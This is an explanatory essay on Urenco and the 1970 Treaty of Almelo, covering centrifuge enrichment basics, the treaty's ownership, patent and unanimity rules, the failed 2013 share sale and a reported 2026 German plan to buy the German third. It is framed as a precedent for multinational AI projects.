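# Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo: how three states share control of uranium enrichment, and what it offers AI governance

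## Why three governments pooled their centrifuges

Urenco is a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for nuclear power stations. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, count it among the world's leading enrichment firms. It is based on the Treaty of Almelo, which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed in the Dutch town of that name on 4 March 1970. Under the treaty, the three countries moved their work on the gas centrifuge, a machine that can make both reactor fuel and material for bombs, into jointly owned companies overseen by a committee of the three governments. Urenco and the committee still operate. Recently, people who design international projects to build the most advanced AI systems have looked to the arrangement as an example of several states sharing control of a technology they did not want to spread.

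### How a centrifuge plant works

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of one element that differ in weight. About 99.3 per cent is uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent is the lighter uranium-235. Only uranium-235 splits when slow neutrons strike it, and this splitting keeps a power reactor running. A reactor can run on natural uranium if its designers surround the fuel with very pure graphite or heavy water. The most common type uses ordinary water and needs enriched uranium, in which the share of uranium-235 has been raised.

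How far uranium must be enriched depends on its use. Power reactors used fuel enriched to about 3 per cent when *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* (Krass, 1983) was published, and most now use somewhat more. Ship reactors need at least 10 per cent, and nuclear submarines and many small research reactors use 90 per cent or above. Uranium metal enriched to less than 10 per cent cannot produce a nuclear explosion, however much of it there is. Above that level, the amount needed for an explosion falls quickly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world, classes uranium below 20 per cent as low-enriched (LEU) and uranium at or above 20 per cent as highly enriched (HEU). LEU enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent is called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU).

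The isotopes behave too similarly for chemistry to be much help in separating them, so a centrifuge uses their small difference in mass. Uranium hexafluoride gas spins inside a cylinder whose wall moves at twice the speed of sound or faster, and the spin presses the gas outwards. Lighter molecules diffuse back against this pressure slightly more readily, so gas near the axis ends up slightly richer in uranium-235 than gas near the wall. The outward pressing does not itself separate the isotopes, as Krass explains, because it accelerates light and heavy molecules at the same rate.

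A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so operators link many in a cascade. Centrifuges running in parallel form a stage, which increases throughput, and connecting stages in series increases enrichment. Each stage sends its richer stream forward and its poorer stream back. Enriched product leaves at one end of the cascade and depleted uranium, called "tails", at the other.

Enrichment plants sell their work in separative work units (SWU), measured in kilograms or tonnes. According to an MIT class note, separative work is proportional to the total flow of material inside an ideal cascade, and so are the energy and capital a plant needs. This makes SWU a useful measure of a plant's cost. Krass estimated that each centrifuge of the early 1980s produced 5 to 100 SWU a year, so a plant producing a million SWU a year needed at least ten thousand machines.

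### Reactor fuel and bombs from the same machines

For F kilograms of feed, P of product and T of tails, the separative work is

SWU = P·V(xp) + T·V(xt) − F·V(xf), with V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x))

where xf, xp and xt are the shares of uranium-235 in feed, product and tails. The function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the material approaches purity in either. Since the uranium that goes in must come out again, each kilogram of product takes (xp − xt)/(xf − xt) kilograms of feed.

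If the feed is natural uranium at 0.711 per cent and the tails are at 0.3 per cent, V(xf) is 4.869 and V(xt) is 5.771. Fuel at 4.5 per cent then requires 2.780 + 9.219 × 5.771 − 10.219 × 4.869, or about 6.2 SWU per kilogram. The same calculation for 90 per cent gives about 193 SWU per kilogram.

| Per kilogram of product | 4.5 per cent (reactor fuel) | 90 per cent (weapons-grade) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium fed in | 10.2 kg | 218.2 kg |
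| Tails | 9.2 kg | 217.2 kg |
| V(xp) | 2.780 | 1.758 |
| Separative work | 6.2 SWU | 192.9 SWU |

Producing 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, roughly what the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb, takes about 4,800 separative work units (SWU), or 4.8 tonnes of separative work. Urenco's German plant at Gronau is licensed for 4,500 tonnes a year. On paper, it could do the enrichment work for one bomb in a little over nine hours.

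Starting from reactor fuel shortens the job further. Making a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes 218 kilograms of natural uranium, but only about 21 kilograms of fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent. Producing that commercial fuel takes 133 of the 193 separative work units (SWU) needed to turn natural uranium into bomb material, or more than two thirds of the total.

A plant much smaller than Gronau could also enrich enough uranium for bombs. Bannink, who wrote a critical history of Urenco for the newsletter *Nuclear Monitor*, gives a rule of thumb that 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year supplies about eight large reactors. One such reactor therefore uses as much separative work each year as 26 bombs would. The three governments planned their first plants at 50 tonnes a year, each with capacity for about ten bombs a year.

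These figures compare amounts of work. They leave out the time an operator would need to rearrange and refill the cascades, and the inspectors who might notice. *The gas centrifuge and the nonproliferation of nuclear weapons*, a Princeton conference paper, argues that an operator can reconfigure a centrifuge plant for weapon-grade uranium comparatively quickly, and that intelligence services have almost no technical means of finding a secret one. Plants using the older method, gaseous diffusion, which pushes the gas through porous barriers, were far slower to convert and far easier to find. The wartime American diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was almost half a mile long. Krass dismisses the idea of reaching high enrichment by running the product through such a plant again, because the material took so long to work its way through. The centrifuge ended two decades in which governments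 had assumed that only the richest states could afford to enrich uranium for a bomb.

### One supplier and three programmes

In the 1950s, West European countries that wanted enriched uranium bought it from the United States, and the US government wanted to keep it that way. Under the Atoms for Peace policy, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953, it shared reactors, fuel and know-how with friendly countries but withheld enrichment technology. According to Krass, it did so because an enrichment plant gave its owner direct access to weapons material and freed the owner from American supply, on which the American inspection system depended.

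Europeans tried several times to get round this. After Washington refused to help, Britain built its own diffusion plant at Capenhurst in north-west England. France asked for British help with a similar plant in 1954, but the talks collapsed when the United States objected. A plan for a joint plant under Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, faded after the United States offered cheap and plentiful fuel. In 1957 the French, West German and Italian defence ministers agreed to build a plant together, but de Gaulle cancelled the plan the next year because he did not want to bring West Germany closer to nuclear arms. When West Germany and Italy raised the idea of a European plant again in 1966, neither Britain nor France would give West Germany access to diffusion technology. Britain offered a purely commercial share in a larger Capenhurst, but West Germany was not interested.

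By then West Germany had another route to enrichment. The chemist Wilhelm Groth and colleagues had built centrifuges during the war and, according to Bannink, had enriched 100 grams of uranium to as much as 7 per cent by early 1943. Groth continued this work after 1945 almost without a break. Other scientists, among them the Austrian Gernot Zippe, developed a smaller and more powerful centrifuge as prisoners in the Soviet Union and brought the knowledge home in the late 1950s. Documents at the National Security Archive show that in 1960 experts at the US Atomic Energy Commission judged the West German programme the "most extensive and most complete" in the world. One Commission official worried that China might some day buy the technology on the open market. The Commission asked Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to make their centrifuge work secret, and they did. Burr, in *The United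 States and Gas Centrifuge Technology*, dates the resulting understanding to 1960 and calls the wider American approach a policy of denial.

The Dutch programme was smaller. The physicist Jaap Kistemaker began it in 1954, and for much of the 1960s its backers doubted that it would work. In 1968 the team started up a test array of 70 centrifuges, half the number planned, because money had run out. A few weeks later, probably on 17 December, all 70 imploded at once. The Netherlands was by then discussing a joint project with Britain and West Germany, and Bannink reports that it kept the accident secret from both.

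Britain already had a working diffusion plant when it took up the centrifuge. Its engineers had an efficient centrifuge design by 1966. After two years of tests, they concluded that it would be cheaper than diffusion and stopped developing the older method.

### From The Hague to Almelo

Ministers of the three countries met in The Hague on 25 November 1968 and produced a declaration of principles. Tony Benn, Britain's Minister of Technology, had announced the meeting to Parliament three days earlier, according to Hansard (1968), the official record of debates. The three governments met again in London on 11 March 1969, and each sent a foreign-affairs representative and a minister for science, technology or economics, according to Hansard (1969).

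The three governments did not agree to found Urenco at the London meeting, although Bannink treats it as the point when they did. Five weeks later Fred Mulley, a Foreign Office minister, told the Commons that the three had reached agreement in principle on certain issues and that "no final decision has yet been taken" (Hansard, 1969). The Dutch were evidently confident all the same, since they had bought land for a plant at Almelo the day after the meeting.

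Benn announced the agreed terms to the Commons on 19 December 1969. His statement, printed in Hansard (1969) with a text agreed by all three governments, described two joint enterprises, one to own and operate enrichment plants and one to design and build them. A Joint Committee of the three governments would supervise both. Capacity would start at 50 tonnes each at Capenhurst and Almelo and grow with demand to a combined 350. West Germany and the Netherlands belonged to Euratom, whose rules required them to show the draft to the European Commission before signing. The Commission accepted their explanations on 18 February 1970, and the three governments signed the treaty two weeks later. According to the Dutch treaty register, Verdragenbank, Britain ratified it in March 1971, the Netherlands in June and West Germany on 19 July, the day it took effect.

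### What each government wanted

All three governments expected a boom in nuclear power and wanted a European source of fuel for it, though their other interests differed. They set out this shared reasoning in the preamble to their treaty, which the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office published as *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971).

Benn made the British case by arguing that the centrifuge would enrich uranium more cheaply than diffusion, that the product would compete with the American price, and that the work would help the balance of payments. When two members asked what the deal meant for the argument over joining the Common Market, Benn replied that it "bears not at all" on the question. But *Spinning into Europe* (2002), an article based on released official documents, finds that Harold Wilson's government used the project to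 help its bid for entry. The government hoped that limiting the partnership to the Dutch and the West Germans would weaken France's leading role in Europe and its tie with Bonn.

West Germany wanted to be more than a customer for enriched uranium, but other countries had refused it a larger role since the 1950s. Bannink adds that it had another commercial motive, because it wanted plutonium for a new type of reactor and the United States did not let buyers of its enriched uranium reprocess the spent fuel. Bannink also argues that an enrichment industry kept a weapons option open for its owners, but cites no document in which a government stated that aim. More of the Dutch motive has to be inferred. The Netherlands had a real enrichment programme but too little money for it, and a joint venture brought two partners to share the cost and a plant on Dutch soil.

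Centrifuge enrichment raised fears of a West German bomb. In 1960 a Labour member warned the Commons that German centrifuges would spread cheap hydrogen bombs. In May 1969 another Labour member, Edwin Brooks, opened a late-night debate on the anxiety that the project was causing in Britain, in much of Europe and "not least among the leaders of the Soviet Union" (Hansard 1969). Bannink reports that the three governments put the German pilot plant in the Netherlands "for political reasons". Even so, at Whitsun 1970 some 2,500 people at a Dutch communist youth camp in Almelo took up the slogan "No A-bomb via Almelo".

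The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), open for signature since July 1968, was taking shape in the same months. It divides states into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspection, but may enrich uranium for peaceful use. The centrifuge project joined one nuclear-weapon state to two states without nuclear weapons. When Brooks asked in April 1969 whether the project depended on West Germany signing the NPT, Mulley said that was for the West Germans to decide and promised only that any agreement would conform to Britain's own obligations.

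West Germany signed the NPT on 28 November 1969, three weeks before Benn's statement. The NPT came into force on 5 March 1970, the day after the ceremony at Almelo, but West Germany and the Netherlands did not ratify it until May 1975, almost four years after the Almelo treaty had taken effect. During those years, the two countries were not yet bound by the NPT, but they were bound by the Almelo treaty's own ban on helping any non-weapon state get a bomb. Its drafters borrowed the NPT's 1967 cut-off and made the ban cover the treaty's own members.

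In December 1969 the three governments called their joint enterprises a substantial contribution to non-proliferation. Krass thinks that such aims had little to do with Europe's first attempts at shared enrichment, and that fuel independence and money mattered much more. The evidence from 1968 to 1970 mostly supports this view. Non-proliferation was a condition the partners had to meet before parliaments and neighbours would tolerate any West German enrichment. It still shaped the result. The NPT would have allowed West Germany to have a plant entirely under its own control, but the Almelo terms gave Britain and the Netherlands a say over what happened to German centrifuge technology.

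From the two sites of 1970 the enterprise has grown to four plants:

- Almelo, in the eastern Netherlands, where the first commercial plant opened in October 1977
- Capenhurst, in north-west England, which opened a month before Almelo
- Gronau, in Germany close to the Dutch border, at work since 1985
- Eunice, in New Mexico, at work since 2010 and the only one outside the three treaty states

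## The joint company: equal shares, exclusivity and changes of owner

The commercial terms of the partnership are in Articles I, III and IV of the Treaty of Almelo and in an annex on patents. The Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad, printed them in English and Dutch in *Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden, de Bondsrepubliek Duitsland en het Verenigd* (1970). They cover who may own the joint business, what the governments give up in return for a share, and who profits from the inventions. They do not settle who will own the business over time, which became a political question in 2013 and again in 2026.

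### Equal interest

Under Article I the three governments promote "joint industrial enterprises" that build and run centrifuge plants and otherwise exploit the process "on a commercial basis". Each government may take part itself or through a commercial entity it nominates, "on a basis of equality of interest" with the other two. The German text, printed in HMSO's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), has the same legal force and uses a more concrete phrase, *auf der Grundlage gleicher Anteile* (on the basis of equal shares).

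Each country had a right to a third of the joint company, whatever it contributed. Britain brought a tested centrifuge, while the Netherlands' test array had been wrecked.

The option to nominate somebody else mattered most to West Germany, where companies came to hold the national third. Article I does not require a nominee to come from the country that nominates it or to have any expertise in uranium, so on the wording alone, a government could nominate a foreign pension fund. However, the Joint Committee has to approve the make-up of the enterprises.

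### Giving up the right to compete

Article III stops a government that owns a third of the joint company from building a rival to it. No government may carry on commercial enrichment by centrifuge outside the partnership, or "promote or assist in any way" anybody else who does. The ban covers only centrifuges, so Britain could go on running its diffusion plant at Capenhurst. It also covers only commercial work, and other articles govern what a government may do with centrifuges for military purposes.

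For research, the drafters gave the joint enterprise a right of first refusal and applied it twice:

1. A government that wants to start new centrifuge research for commercial ends must first offer the programme to the joint enterprise, which has four months to accept.
2. If the enterprise does not accept, the government may run the programme itself.
3. Before using the results, the government must offer them to the enterprise on fair and reasonable terms and wait up to four months more.
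4. If the enterprise again does not accept, the government may use the results.

Silence counts as refusal, so the company cannot block a national programme by failing to answer the offer. It could accept a programme and then neglect it, because Article III sets no timetable for the work after acceptance. It is not entirely clear what happens after two refusals, but the general ban on outside exploitation is "subject to the provisions of this Article", which seems to mean that a government may then exploit the results on its own. If so, a government can keep a promising idea, but it must first show it to a company that its partners co-own and wait up to eight months.

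Each country had given up the right to build alone, so it needed some assurance that the joint company would serve it. Article III therefore obliges the company to use its "best endeavours" to meet every order for enrichment from customers in the three countries, even if it has to build new capacity. If the company can't fully fund that capacity and the customer's own government or firms provide the missing money, it must fill the order. For example, suppose a Dutch utility's order requires €300 million of new plant, the company can raise €200 million, and the British and German governments offer nothing. If the Dutch government or Dutch firms provide the remaining €100 million, the company must fill the order. A country that wants more enrichment than the others can in effect buy the expansion, though the Joint Committee still has to approve the site of any major plant. The company has neither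 obligation to customers outside the three countries.

These arrangements bind a government only while it remains a party to the treaty. Since July 1981, ten years after the treaty took effect, any of the three governments has been able to leave on one year's notice. A government that left would still be bound by the treaty's rules on secrecy, peaceful use and safeguards, but not by its ban on competing. It could therefore build its own commercial plants, as long as it kept protecting the secrets it had learned as a partner.

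### Sharing the patents

Each country had its own patents, designs and know-how. Under Annex I, each government had to do everything in its power to get the joint enterprise a free licence to use them, with the right to sub-license. The licence was non-exclusive, so the original holder kept its patent.

Free licences combined with equal shares would have been a poor bargain for whichever country had the best machine. The annex deals with this through a royalty. Once the enterprises had settled on their first joint plant design, an Evaluation Group with one member from each country would hear the patent holders and judge how much each country's older rights had contributed to it. The group would also fix a royalty as a percentage of the value of plants built to that design. The Joint Committee would then choose a cut-off period, add up the value of the plants firmly ordered within it, and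 tell the company what to pay. For country *i* the payment comes to

payment(i) = r × V × s(i)

where r is the royalty rate, V the value of the plants and s(i) the country's share of the contribution. With invented figures, a 2 per cent royalty on £100 million of plant would yield £2 million, and a country responsible for half the design would receive £1 million of it.

This meant the governments didn't have to argue in 1970 over whose centrifuge was best. They could wait until engineers had chosen a design and then pay for the technical contributions to it. A stronger contribution earned money for a limited time but brought no additional shares or votes.

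Inventions made after the treaty took effect go to the company. An inventor or national laboratory that files a patent application has six months to transfer the rights. The company then licenses them free for any work inside the partnership. It must also license them on reasonable commercial terms to firms in the three countries for purposes other than centrifuge enrichment, so a manufacturer could, for example, use a new bearing in a different machine. The governments may not challenge one another's patents or the company's, or help anyone else do so. A government that runs its own research programme must send the company full details of any resulting patent application, and the company may seek patent protection in countries where the inventor has not done so.

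Article IV adds that a government may use or share information it receives under the treaty only for the purposes of the partnership. Together, these rules moved the centre of European centrifuge knowledge from three national programmes into one business. By 2013 that centre had moved again, to the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which Urenco owns jointly with a French firm.

### Why an English company

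Urenco was formed as an English private limited company on 31 August 1971, six weeks after the treaty took effect, according to its *Governance*. States often choose another form for joint projects. CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is an international organisation that its member states created by treaty. It has its own legal personality under international law, and its host countries have granted it immunity from their courts and from searches of its premises.

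The Treaty of Almelo does not explain the choice of a company, or even require one. It refers to "enterprises" and leaves the founding documents to the Joint Committee. But its commercial articles point to several reasons, and the plainest is that the governments wanted a business that would compete with American enrichment on price. Under Article I, the aim of joint research is "to achieve and maintain a competitive position". A competitive enrichment business has to borrow, sign long-term supply contracts and answer in court if it fails to deliver. Lenders and electricity companies know how to deal with a limited company, and would have had more trouble with a body that could plead immunity when they sued it.

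The right to nominate a commercial entity supports the same conclusion. A group of German industrial firms could become shareholders in place of their government, but they could not have joined an international organisation in its place, because the members of such organisations are normally states.

The governments probably also preferred a company that stayed subject to each country's inspectors, police and courts because it gave them more control. Under the treaty's second annex, each government enforces secrecy on its own soil, with its own security agency and criminal law. Immunity for the plants and their staff would have made that harder.

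The company form also has drawbacks. One is that the law of a single partner, Britain, governs the company's internal affairs. Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 obliges Urenco's directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, with regard to employees, customers and the wider community. It does not mention the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Urenco, shareholder agreements and the company's constitution define the roles of the owners and the Board, while the treaty defines the role of the supervising governments. The Joint Committee takes no part in daily business, but Urenco's managers meet it from time to time.

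Another drawback is that treaties bind states. In English law, a treaty does not by itself impose duties on a private company, so the governments have to apply their commitments to Urenco through other methods, such as national legislation, licences, contracts or shareholder votes. Britain and the Netherlands can vote as owners. Germany supervises Urenco but owns none of it, so it has to rely on the other methods.

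And a company has shares, which an owner may want to sell. No member of CERN can put its membership on the market.

### Who has held the shares

Annex I lists the bodies that held each country's centrifuge rights in 1970. They were not necessarily the first shareholders, but the list indicates which institutions backed each national programme. Two of the names still appear in the ownership today.

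| Country | Holders of centrifuge rights in 1970 | Holder of the third in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The government; the UK Atomic Energy Authority | The government, through Enrichment Investments Limited |
| Netherlands | The government; the Reactor Centrum Nederland foundation; Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland | The government, through Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland |
| Germany | The government; Gesellschaft für Kernverfahrenstechnik; Gesellschaft für nukleare Verfahrenstechnik; Uran-Isotopentrennungs-Gesellschaft | RWE and E.ON, half each, through Uranit UK Limited |

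"Uranit" is short for the last German name, and the owners behind that name changed. E.ON was formed in 2000 by the merger of two older groups, so at least its half of the German third passed to it from a predecessor. Hibbs and Rengifo report that Urenco shares changed hands at times after 1971 but always stayed with state-owned or commercial bodies incorporated in the three treaty countries. Article I does not require this, so as far as the treaty goes it was custom.

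Two electricity companies, RWE and E.ON, therefore ended up owning the German third. Both ran nuclear power stations, so they had a reason to own a fuel supplier. But by 2013 they had wanted to sell for more than a decade, mainly for reasons of business strategy, and the German government's 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power made their decision final.

### The sale that began in 2013

For part of 2013, all three one-third stakes in Urenco were for sale. The British government wanted the money to reduce the national debt, in line with its policy of selling public assets. In April it announced that it would go ahead with selling some or all of its stake, provided the sale protected Britain's security and non-proliferation interests and gave taxpayers value for money. Germany's economics ministry had told lawmakers in January that it would accept new owners if non-proliferation, the protection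 of the technology and Urenco's economic health were secure.

The Netherlands was the reluctant partner, and in 2012 it still wanted to keep the existing owners for security and non-proliferation reasons. The Dutch government changed its position in May 2013, partly because officials expected a better price if all three thirds were sold together, which would give the buyer control of the company.

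At the end of 2012, Urenco could supply 16.9 million separative work units a year and served nearly 30 per cent of the world market. Some estimates put its value at about $15 billion. Press reports named possible buyers in Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

As a condition of its consent, the Dutch government wanted the three governments to hold control rights that would override those of any future shareholder. Hibbs and Rengifo summarise these rights, and the table compares each with what the 1970 treaty already provided.

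| Right the Dutch wanted for the governments | Under the 1970 treaty |
|---|---|
| Oversight of Urenco's compliance with the treaty | Yes |
| A say over new enrichment contracts | Only where material or equipment leaves the three countries |
| A say over the disposal of radioactive waste | No |
| A say in hiring directors | No |
| Dismissal of directors who expose Urenco to proliferation, safety or supply risks | No |
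| Approval of each shareholder | Yes, through approval of the enterprises' make-up |
| Approval of the size of each holding | Yes, by the same route |
| Removal of a shareholder's voting rights | No |
| A veto over later purchases and sales of shares | In part |
| Approval of changes in company structure | Yes |

The veto over later sales addressed the problem of future owners, whom the governments could not vet in 2013. They could examine the first buyer, but that buyer might sell to somebody else five or ten years later, or be taken over itself. The treaty only partly solves this problem. The Joint Committee approves the make-up of the joint enterprises, but the treaty has no provision for when somebody buys the company that owns the shareholder.

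Several of the rights with no basis in the treaty were also the ones most likely to deter a buyer. Investors pay extra for control because it lets them choose the directors and vote the shares. The Dutch government hoped to get the price of a controlling stake, but its terms would have let the governments remove directors and suspend voting rights, so a buyer would have had less control than it paid for.

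Hibbs and Rengifo argued at the time that a sale would be unlikely to raise the risk of proliferation, whoever bought. The governments, not the shareholders, are responsible for protecting the technology, and Urenco's owners do not see it anyway. The designs belong to ETC, and shareholders have no seat on the separate committee of governments that oversees it. Urenco's own plants are in principle sealed to the company that runs them. A new owner could not get a plant built in its own country unless all three governments agreed, and it would struggle to weaken the treaties, which have proved very hard to amend. Hibbs and Rengifo also pointed out that RWE and E.ON, both private companies, had never challenged the governments' authority over the secrets.

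Hibbs and Rengifo also saw a risk that owners from outside the three countries might press the Joint Committee to relax its oversight of some operations. The sealing also has gaps, because ETC has had to share some design information with safety regulators and with people who build the centrifuges. They therefore wanted the three governments to make a new agreement that would set out their duties and rights in more detail while leaving routine business to the shareholders.

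The paper's argument is persuasive on the narrow matter of stolen or leaked designs. The worst leak in Urenco's history happened in the 1970s, when every shareholder was Dutch, German or British, so the owners' nationality did not prevent it. But the argument depends on all three governments staying alert for as long as the company exists, and the paper's evidence on that point mostly concerns the Netherlands. It quotes a European enrichment expert who was sure that, if a shareholder tried to sway a sensitive decision, "the Netherlands would say no". Besides non-proliferation, the Dutch conditions covered nuclear safety and security of supply, which an owner with no access to the designs could still harm by withholding investment from a plant.

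From May 2013 British and German officials, along with interested buyers, told the Dutch that new owners would not accept shares on such terms. In October the three governments were still negotiating and hoped for an agreement in November. No sale followed, and thirteen years later the same three parties still hold a third each. The clash over control rights is the best-documented obstacle, and it was enough to stop a sale because any one of the three governments could block it. The market may also have played a part, since enrichment prices fell for years after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which gave sellers less reason to hurry and buyers less reason to accept awkward conditions.

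### Germany's plan to buy in

RWE and E.ON still held their unwanted shares when a new buyer appeared in November 2026. On 12 November, the draft federal budget for 2027 gained a new €4 billion item for acquiring and holding stakes in energy companies, during a Bundestag committee's final review. The next day *Die Welt* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that the government meant to buy the German third of Urenco. Sources in the Bundestag confirmed the plan to the news agency dpa, whose account BÖRSE ONLINE carried. The ministries, Urenco and the two utilities declined to comment.

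By most accounts, the motive was to keep others out. *Tysklands energiplan* (Stenlund, 2026) cites a report in the newspaper *Handelsblatt* that Berlin acted after Britain asked it to help keep Urenco under European control. Government sources told the paper of American interest in buying into the company, and said the German government quickly agreed to take the shares to prevent such a purchase. All of this comes from unnamed officials, and no government had confirmed it when the reports came out.

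Insiders quoted in *Die Welt* gave two reasons for RWE and E.ON to sell their stakes in Urenco. A stake in a fuel producer had lost its strategic value once Germany gave up nuclear power, and Urenco was becoming more active in military nuclear work at Britain's request. Investors seem to have liked the idea of a sale. E.ON's shares rose 1.5 per cent on the day and RWE's 0.3 per cent, according to taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026).

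A price of €4 billion for a third of Urenco implies about €12 billion for the whole company. A 2013 estimate of $15 billion was worth about €11 billion at the time, so the implied value has hardly risen in thirteen years, even before allowing for inflation. Urenco's business looks healthier than this suggests. Its order book stood at €27.3 billion in mid-2026, which World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026) called a record. In the same article, Laurent Odeh, Urenco's chief commercial officer, explained how the company plans to add capacity in response. The orders are future sales spread over many years. They don't show how much of the money will be profit, but they do show that customers want long contracts. If the German government does pay €4 billion, it may be getting a fair deal, though a buyer would need to see the accounts to know.

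The purchase drew support from people who see it as defence policy. Roderich Kiesewetter, a foreign and defence specialist in the governing Christian Democratic party (CDU), welcomed it in *Kiesewetter begrüßt geplanten Urenco-Einstieg des Bundes* (2026). *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported, citing people in the governing coalition, that other European states also wanted the investment.

In *Atomare Rüstung*, Wyputta (2026) collected critical reactions from anti-nuclear groups, environmental associations and politicians of the Greens and the Left. Matthias Eickhoff, of an alliance against nuclear plants in the Münsterland, the region around Gronau, rejected any direct or indirect German part in a nuclear arms race through Urenco. The most awkward critic for Berlin was Mona Neubaur, the Green economics minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, who also heads nuclear supervision in the state, where the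 Gronau plant stands. She said the reports left her stunned, and complained that the federal government would be spending a gigantic sum while backing a shift of the company from energy towards military use.

The Bundestag scheduled its final vote on the 2027 budget for 27 November (Hausding, 2026, *Ausgaben von 555,94 Milliarden Euro für 2027 geplant*). Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Bundeshaushalt* (2026) reported that the budget had passed, but it is unclear whether it still included the €4 billion. Even if it did, a budget item only permits the government to spend the money. The sellers would still have to agree a contract, and the British and Dutch governments would have to approve the new owner in the Joint Committee. Britain's approval should be easy to get, since it reportedly asked for the purchase.

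### What the shares add to the treaty

Germany is reportedly ready to pay €4 billion to prevent an American purchase of the German third of Urenco. It could already block the purchase without paying anything, because the sale would change the make-up of the joint enterprise, and the committee that must agree to such changes unanimously includes Germany.

A vote against a buyer leaves the shares with RWE and E.ON, which have wanted to sell them for more than twenty years and could keep returning with new bidders. Each refusal would also have to go to the bidder's government, and publicly turning down the United States would be unpleasant in a year when Europe depends on it for much else. Owning the shares spares Berlin these repeated refusals. It also prevents a buyer from gaining an interest in Urenco indirectly, by taking control of RWE or E.ON, which are both listed companies.

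As an owner, Germany would also gain a say in matters that the treaty leaves to the business. The shareholders decide who sits on the Board, how much profit the company pays out and how much it invests. These decisions matter now because Urenco is planning to expand, and a government may want a plant for strategic reasons before any customer has signed for it. Under Article III, Germany could already force an expansion by paying for it, but only to fill an order from a customer in one of the three countries, and Germany no longer has power reactors that need fuel.

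The governments' shares add much less to non-proliferation. Germany has supervised Urenco for decades without owning any of it, while Britain and the Netherlands have been both supervisors and owners, which allows a rough comparison. The three have equal votes, and Hibbs and Rengifo found no sign that private ownership of the German third had weakened the protection of the technology. State ownership may even work against non-proliferation, because a government that owns a third of Urenco earns money from the exports it has to judge. Britain and the Netherlands have long had this conflict of interest, and until now Germany has been the only supervisor without it.

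The purchase would also remove two owners who disliked the company's move into military work. They were a weak check on it, since they responded by looking to sell their shares. But commercial owners with customers and a reputation to protect have at least some reason to object to such work. If the German state replaces them, governments alone will decide whether the company does it, and two of the three will reportedly have arranged the sale with each other.

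## The Joint Committee and the rule of unanimity

The three governments have an equal say in supervising Urenco, whatever stake each has in the company. They supervise it through the Joint Committee, whose rules are in Article II of the treaty, reprinted in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). Each government sends one accredited representative, who has one vote and may bring advisers. The committee makes all decisions unanimously. The chair passes to another government every year and carries no extra vote. The governments share the running costs equally, and the committee writes its own rules of procedure, which must provide for the use of English, German and Dutch.

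A government sits on the Joint Committee because it is a party to the treaty, so selling shares does not affect its seat. In December 2014, when RWE and E.ON were trying to sell the German third of Urenco, members of the federal parliament asked the German government whether it would want seats on the company's board. In the Bundestag's *Bieterverfahren zum Verkauf der Urananreicherungsanlagen der Firma URENCO* (2014), the government answered that it had no such plan and would keep its place on the committee.

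### What the committee may decide

The Joint Committee decides most of the matters listed in Article II, but on a few it can only consider a proposal or advise the governments.

| Matter | What the committee does |
|---|---|
| Safeguards | Decides |
| Classification and security procedures | Decides |
| Sending centrifuge information outside the three countries | Decides |
| Licences to use the information or inventions outside the three countries | Decides |
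| Exports of equipment or material from the three countries | Decides |
| Founding documents and make-up of the joint enterprises, and changes to them | Decides |
| Sites of major installations | Decides |
| Research programmes that the governments jointly pay for | Decides |
| Royalties for older patents | Makes the arrangements |
| Meaning of the treaty, when the enterprises ask | Decides |
| Response to technical or economic change that affects the business | Decides or recommends |
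| Changes to the governments' joint share of research costs | Considers |
| Terms of an agreement with another country | Advises |

In December 1969, Benn told the Commons that the committee would supervise matters such as safeguards, security and agreements with other countries, according to Hansard. The treaty also gave the committee some control over the business. Until the company had finished building its first 350 tonnes of annual capacity, the committee had to approve clauses with major financial implications in the main contracts between the joint enterprises.

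The committee cannot admit a new partner. Under Article IX, only the three governments acting together can make an agreement with another state or an international organisation. They did so with France in 2005 by signing the Treaty of Cardiff, whose preamble refers to Article IX.

The committee can issue directives to the joint enterprises, which must carry them out. It can do so only to put its own decisions into effect, so every directive also needs three votes.

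It is less certain how firmly a directive binds the company, since the treaty itself binds only the governments. The governments evidently considered this when the shares were for sale. The first control right on the Dutch list of 2013 was the power to enforce Urenco's treaty obligations, including the committee's decisions. The German government hired two law firms, mainly to advise on English company law, and wanted all three governments to be able to enforce the treaty against Urenco and any future shareholders. Both facts appear in the Bundestag's *Zukunft der Urananreicherungsanlage Gronau und der Urananreicherungsfirma URENCO* (2014).

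The committee gave the company a milder instruction in June 1979, when it asked Urenco to review its security procedures. This was some years after the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands. According to Hansard (1979), the company carried out the review and made recommendations. The British government reviewed its own application of the shared rules at the same time and assured the committee that it was observing them fully.

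### One proposal and three votes

If Urenco wants to send enriched uranium from Almelo to a power company in a country it has never supplied, the proposal goes to the Joint Committee because the material would leave the three treaty countries.

Each government first has to settle its own position. In Germany, the economics ministry was the lead ministry in 2017, and no special body prepared the meetings. Ministries agreed on a position through their ordinary contacts, as the government explained in the Bundestag's *URENCO-Uran für Dual-Use-Atomreaktoren der USA zur Herstellung von Tritium für Atomwaffen* (2017).

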